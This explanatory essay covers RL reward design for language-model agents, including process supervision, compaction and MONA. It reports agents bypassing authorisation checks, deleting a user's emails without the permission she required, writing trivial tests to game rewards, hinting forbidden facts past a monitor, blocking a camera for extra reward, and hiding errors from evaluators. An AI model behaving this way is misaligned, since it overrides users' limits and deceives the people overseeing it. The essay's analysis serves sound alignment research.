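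Let x be the prompt, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the answer, and g any way of scoring a complete answer. Then

final state = (x, y₁, …, y_T), which contains every earlier state and action

reward = g(final state) at the last token and 0 before it, so return = g(whole trajectory)

When the state contains the whole history and there is no discounting, a Markov reward can express any function of the trajectory. For example, it can express a preference for leaving a mug on its original side, because a written record of the run includes where the mug started.

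Some limits remain even when the state contains the whole history, because they also apply to scores for whole trajectories. For example, no score for individual answers can make choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability a model's only best policy.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

Putting the whole reward on the last token doesn't make credit assignment any easier. If a 2,000-token solution ends in the wrong number, the model gets a reward of 0 and no information about which line went wrong. Outcome supervision has this problem because it rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning.

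*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes the best-known early comparison of process and outcome supervision. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others used labels that marked each step of model-written maths solutions as correct or incorrect. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a set of competition problems, considerably more than the outcome-supervised model did.

Later theory made that gap look less fundamental. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) recover step rewards from totals by least squares, as Efroni and colleagues did. They prove that, as runs get longer, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, provided the recorded runs cover the steps a good policy would take.

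The coverage condition is demanding for language models. Coverage depends on how much more often a good policy takes some action in some state than the policy that produced the data. Suppose the data come from 20 random choices between two actions. If the state records only the step number, a good policy takes its preferred action at most twice as often as the data policy. If the state is the whole text, the last state and action together record all 20 choices, and a good policy may produce that exact sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. Including the full history in the state therefore lets a reward express anything, but it also makes the guarantee much weaker.

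Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy works as a step reward, whereas using Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when it starts:

| Attempt | Chance of success after each step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8, 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Long and wrong | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

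The chances after each step are the Q-values, and adding them up favours the wrong answer because it has more promising steps. The same mistake kept the mug robot waiting beside its coaster. The changes in these chances from one step to the next are the advantages, and they add up to the final result minus the starting chance. The starting chance is the same for both attempts, so adding up the advantages ranks them correctly.

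Those chances must still be estimated, and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) does this with a network that also takes as input other attempts at the same prompt and their scores, which makes its estimates much more accurate. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead compares partial reasoning with reference solutions. A successful attempt's total reward rises gradually from 0 to 1, while a failed attempt may stop earning reward where it departs from the reference. A correct but unusual solution might also earn little along the way.

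Step rewards can also introduce errors. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained on step rewards from automatic factual checks with one trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini. The second model often wrote as if thinking out loud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded a self-questioning style instead of correct claims.

Models trained on outcome rewards sometimes learn to judge individual steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this can happen when a model learns to check solutions and is rewarded only for its final verdict. If the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, reasoning that predicts the outcome must contain information about the steps. The argument is weaker when steps and outcome are only loosely linked, such as when an agent can reach the right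 result by a forbidden route.

### Rating a conversation one turn at a time

Rewards for single turns can again fail to express some tasks when the judge or reward model sees less than the full text. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy at the start of a conversation and asks for a sauce recipe five turns later. A rater who sees only the last question and the reply may give a peanut sauce full marks. If the rater sees the whole conversation, they can take the allergy into account while still rating only one turn.

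Training can also cut a conversation into separate turns. *CPGD* (2025) describes a common formulation in which the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action and the episode then ends. Suppose a user reports a fault, and the model can either guess the cause or ask which version of the program the user has:

| First reply | Rating of first reply | Rating of next reply | Total |
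|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The model learns to guess if each reply is its own episode, but it learns to ask a question if training adds up the ratings across replies. A single score for the whole conversation would also favour asking, but training would have to identify which turn was responsible for the score. Alternatively, a rater who can foresee how the question will help could rate it highly straight away.

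### Two agents that leave identical files

Agents based on language models also change things outside the conversation, such as files, bookings and databases. Suppose a user wants a folder tidied and tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. Agent A lists three old drafts, asks for permission to delete them, gets it and deletes them. Agent B deletes the same three drafts without asking. Both folders end up identical, so any reward computed from the files alone gives both agents the same score.

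A bonus for asking doesn't quite solve this, because a third agent could delete the drafts and ask afterwards:

| Agent | Reward for the files | With a 0.5 bonus for asking | Reward that checks the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, then deletes | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B: deletes | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C: deletes, then asks | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column requires the transcript, or at least one bit that records whether the user said yes before the deletion. The reward also has to check the files, because the transcript isn't the complete state. If a delete command fails silently, the transcript may look the same as after a successful one.

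The widely used agent tests τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate customer service, in τ-bench's case for shops and airlines. τ²-bench, the later of the two, scores an agent on the final database and its final communication with the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) points out that an agent that bypasses authorisation can therefore get the same score as one that follows every step. The paper used GPT-5 to check complete τ-bench transcripts from three models against the rules, and found violations in between 27% and 78% of the reported successes. When only successes without violations were counted, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks.

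Besides missing permission, the violations in those figures include misstating a policy, inventing details and leaving a customer's question unanswered. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports that of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 broke at least one rule. That number can mislead, because across all of that model's runs the most common breach by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which is mostly a matter of format. Another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check in seven instances, a more serious but rarer failure. The models tested are now old, so the rates may have changed, but a reward on the final result would still miss the same kinds of breach.

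### When the history no longer fits

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks can exceed that limit. The software around the agent then replaces most of the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Two histories with the same summary become the same state for the agent. If the reward model also reads only the summary, it must give them the same score.

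Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program and could not copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The average number of rules missing per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

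Agents in these runs began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules doesn't explain why they cheated. The timing of compaction made little difference to task scores for the two models that can read the most text. An agent can reread its own files to find out what it has built, but the files don't contain the rules.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, from which they extracted 269 instructions:

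| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is therefore at particular risk, and a reward on the final files can't enforce it. Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog Summer Yue's account of an agent that began deleting emails from her inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. By her account, the size of the inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

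Keeping some text word for word helps. *RECAP* (2026) retains the original task prompt, the summary and the agent's latest action with its result. This preserves rules in the first prompt but not rules that a user adds later. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to also train the agent to write the summary, and success depends on the summary's quality. But if the reward checks only the final files, training gives the agent little reason to keep a rule about permission in the summary.

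A judge with the complete log could still penalise the missing permission, but the agent couldn't know about the rule when it made the deletion. The coffee robot would fail in the same way if it couldn't tell whether anyone had asked for coffee.

### Approving single steps with MONA

Scoring complete runs has a disadvantage that this section's examples have so far left out. The agent may use its early steps to make later rewards easier to get, in ways that the judge doesn't notice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

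immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards the current step, as in TAMER. The agent's foresight has to come from the overseer.

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not explicitly for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose the two options score as follows:

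| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because it maximises the total reward. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.8 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours thorough tests. In the experiment, both methods used the same scores. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy. The agents trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by held-out tests.

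In a second experiment, an agent had to rewrite made-up loan applications without a forbidden fact about the applicant, then decide on each loan using only the rewritten version. The forbidden fact predicted the right decision every time, while a permitted one did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at the forbidden fact through its choice of words, without alerting a monitor. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that fact.

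The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both blocks into the hole for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, but an agent that planned over too many steps blocked the camera.

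#### What approval can convey, and what it costs

An overseer who can see the history can base approval of a single step on everything that came before it. "Ask before deleting" is then easy to convey, because the overseer can approve when the agent asks and disapprove when it deletes something without an earlier yes in the transcript. Approval can also convey a plan whose benefit comes much later, such as asking a user a question now to give a better answer next time, as long as the overseer can see why the step helps.

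MONA's reward can't convey a strategy whose steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, so the method gives up some performance in exchange for plans that people understand. In early 2025, the researchers thought this loss of performance wasn't justified for the systems of the time.

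The size of a step also matters. The Hopper in the backflip experiment acts 125 times per second, and nobody could say which torques deserve approval. Treating a whole jump as one step would make judging possible, but MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output.

The mug robot waited beside its coaster because its reward added up ratings of future prospects over time. MONA avoids this problem by never adding these ratings up.

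However, the approval must not depend on what the agent's action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each run and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass the forbidden fact to that copy. Basing approval on the outcome brought back the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove, even though seeing the outcome would normally make a judge better informed.

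In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the researchers, Filan raised a good objection. If trivial tests are as correct as thorough ones, a reward for correctness gives the agent no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably favoured more complete tests too, as a person would, and that preparations for cheating usually look odd. The researchers hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone, so the experiment depends partly on the scoring model applying a slightly broader standard than its instructions required.

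Filan also recalled an argument by Richard Ngo that an overseer's forecast can be wrong. Someone who approves the first paragraph of a book because the book seems likely to sell well may not foresee that it will turn into propaganda. MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare for a later deception, but the agent can still gain by making the current step look better than it is.

### What a longer clip leaves hidden

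OpenAI reported that in one of the 2017 experiments on learning from clips, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding white lines to the scene. A longer clip from the same angle might not have helped, because it could have shown the same illusion.

People who judge a language model's answers may not see everything in its state. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and others, gives the example of users who rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it has read. The model's state includes those pages, but the rating can't depend on them.

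Suppose an agent can try to install a program. Success is worth 1, failure is worth −5 and not trying is worth 0. An attempt succeeds half the time and then leaves a message in the log. The agent can also hide error messages. When the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, so a blank log seems to be worth −0.5. On average, the options compare like this:

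| What the agent does | True worth | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries and leaves errors visible | −2 | −2 |
| Tries and hides errors | −2 | 0.25 |

A reward fitted to the evaluator's judgements favours hiding errors, even though not trying is the best choice. More comparisons wouldn't change this, because the evaluator already answers consistently.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where the state fully determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose standard training on unlimited comparisons produces a policy that looks best but isn't, while the truly best policy doesn't look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means leading the evaluator to overestimate the policy more, and overjustification means giving up real value to avoid being underestimated.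 For example, an agent whose evaluator distrusts silent logs might print pages of detail that nobody wants to read.

Knowing what the evaluator believed can help. In four small tests based on installing software, standard training never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case also fitted other return functions. They also prove that if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

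*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the gripper. If an evaluator praises a clip because they believe the robot is holding the ball, the praise should count towards holding the ball rather than towards what the robot really did. Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "is holding the ball", because people don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of states. Their theory also allows returns that aren't sums of step rewards.

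They prove that feedback determines the return if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the available views, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur. For the gripper, let h be the worth of holding the ball and f the worth of having the gripper in front of it. Suppose that every clip from the front camera shows the gripper in front of the ball, and the evaluator always believes the robot is holding it. A rating of 1 then means

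h + f = 1

This fits h = 1 and f = 0, which is what the evaluator wants. It also fits h = 0 and f = 1, which would teach the robot to block the camera. If a side view shows the robot holding the ball with its gripper behind it, and the evaluator again rates it 1, then h = 1 and so f = 0. More clips from the front camera, of any length, would only repeat the first equation.
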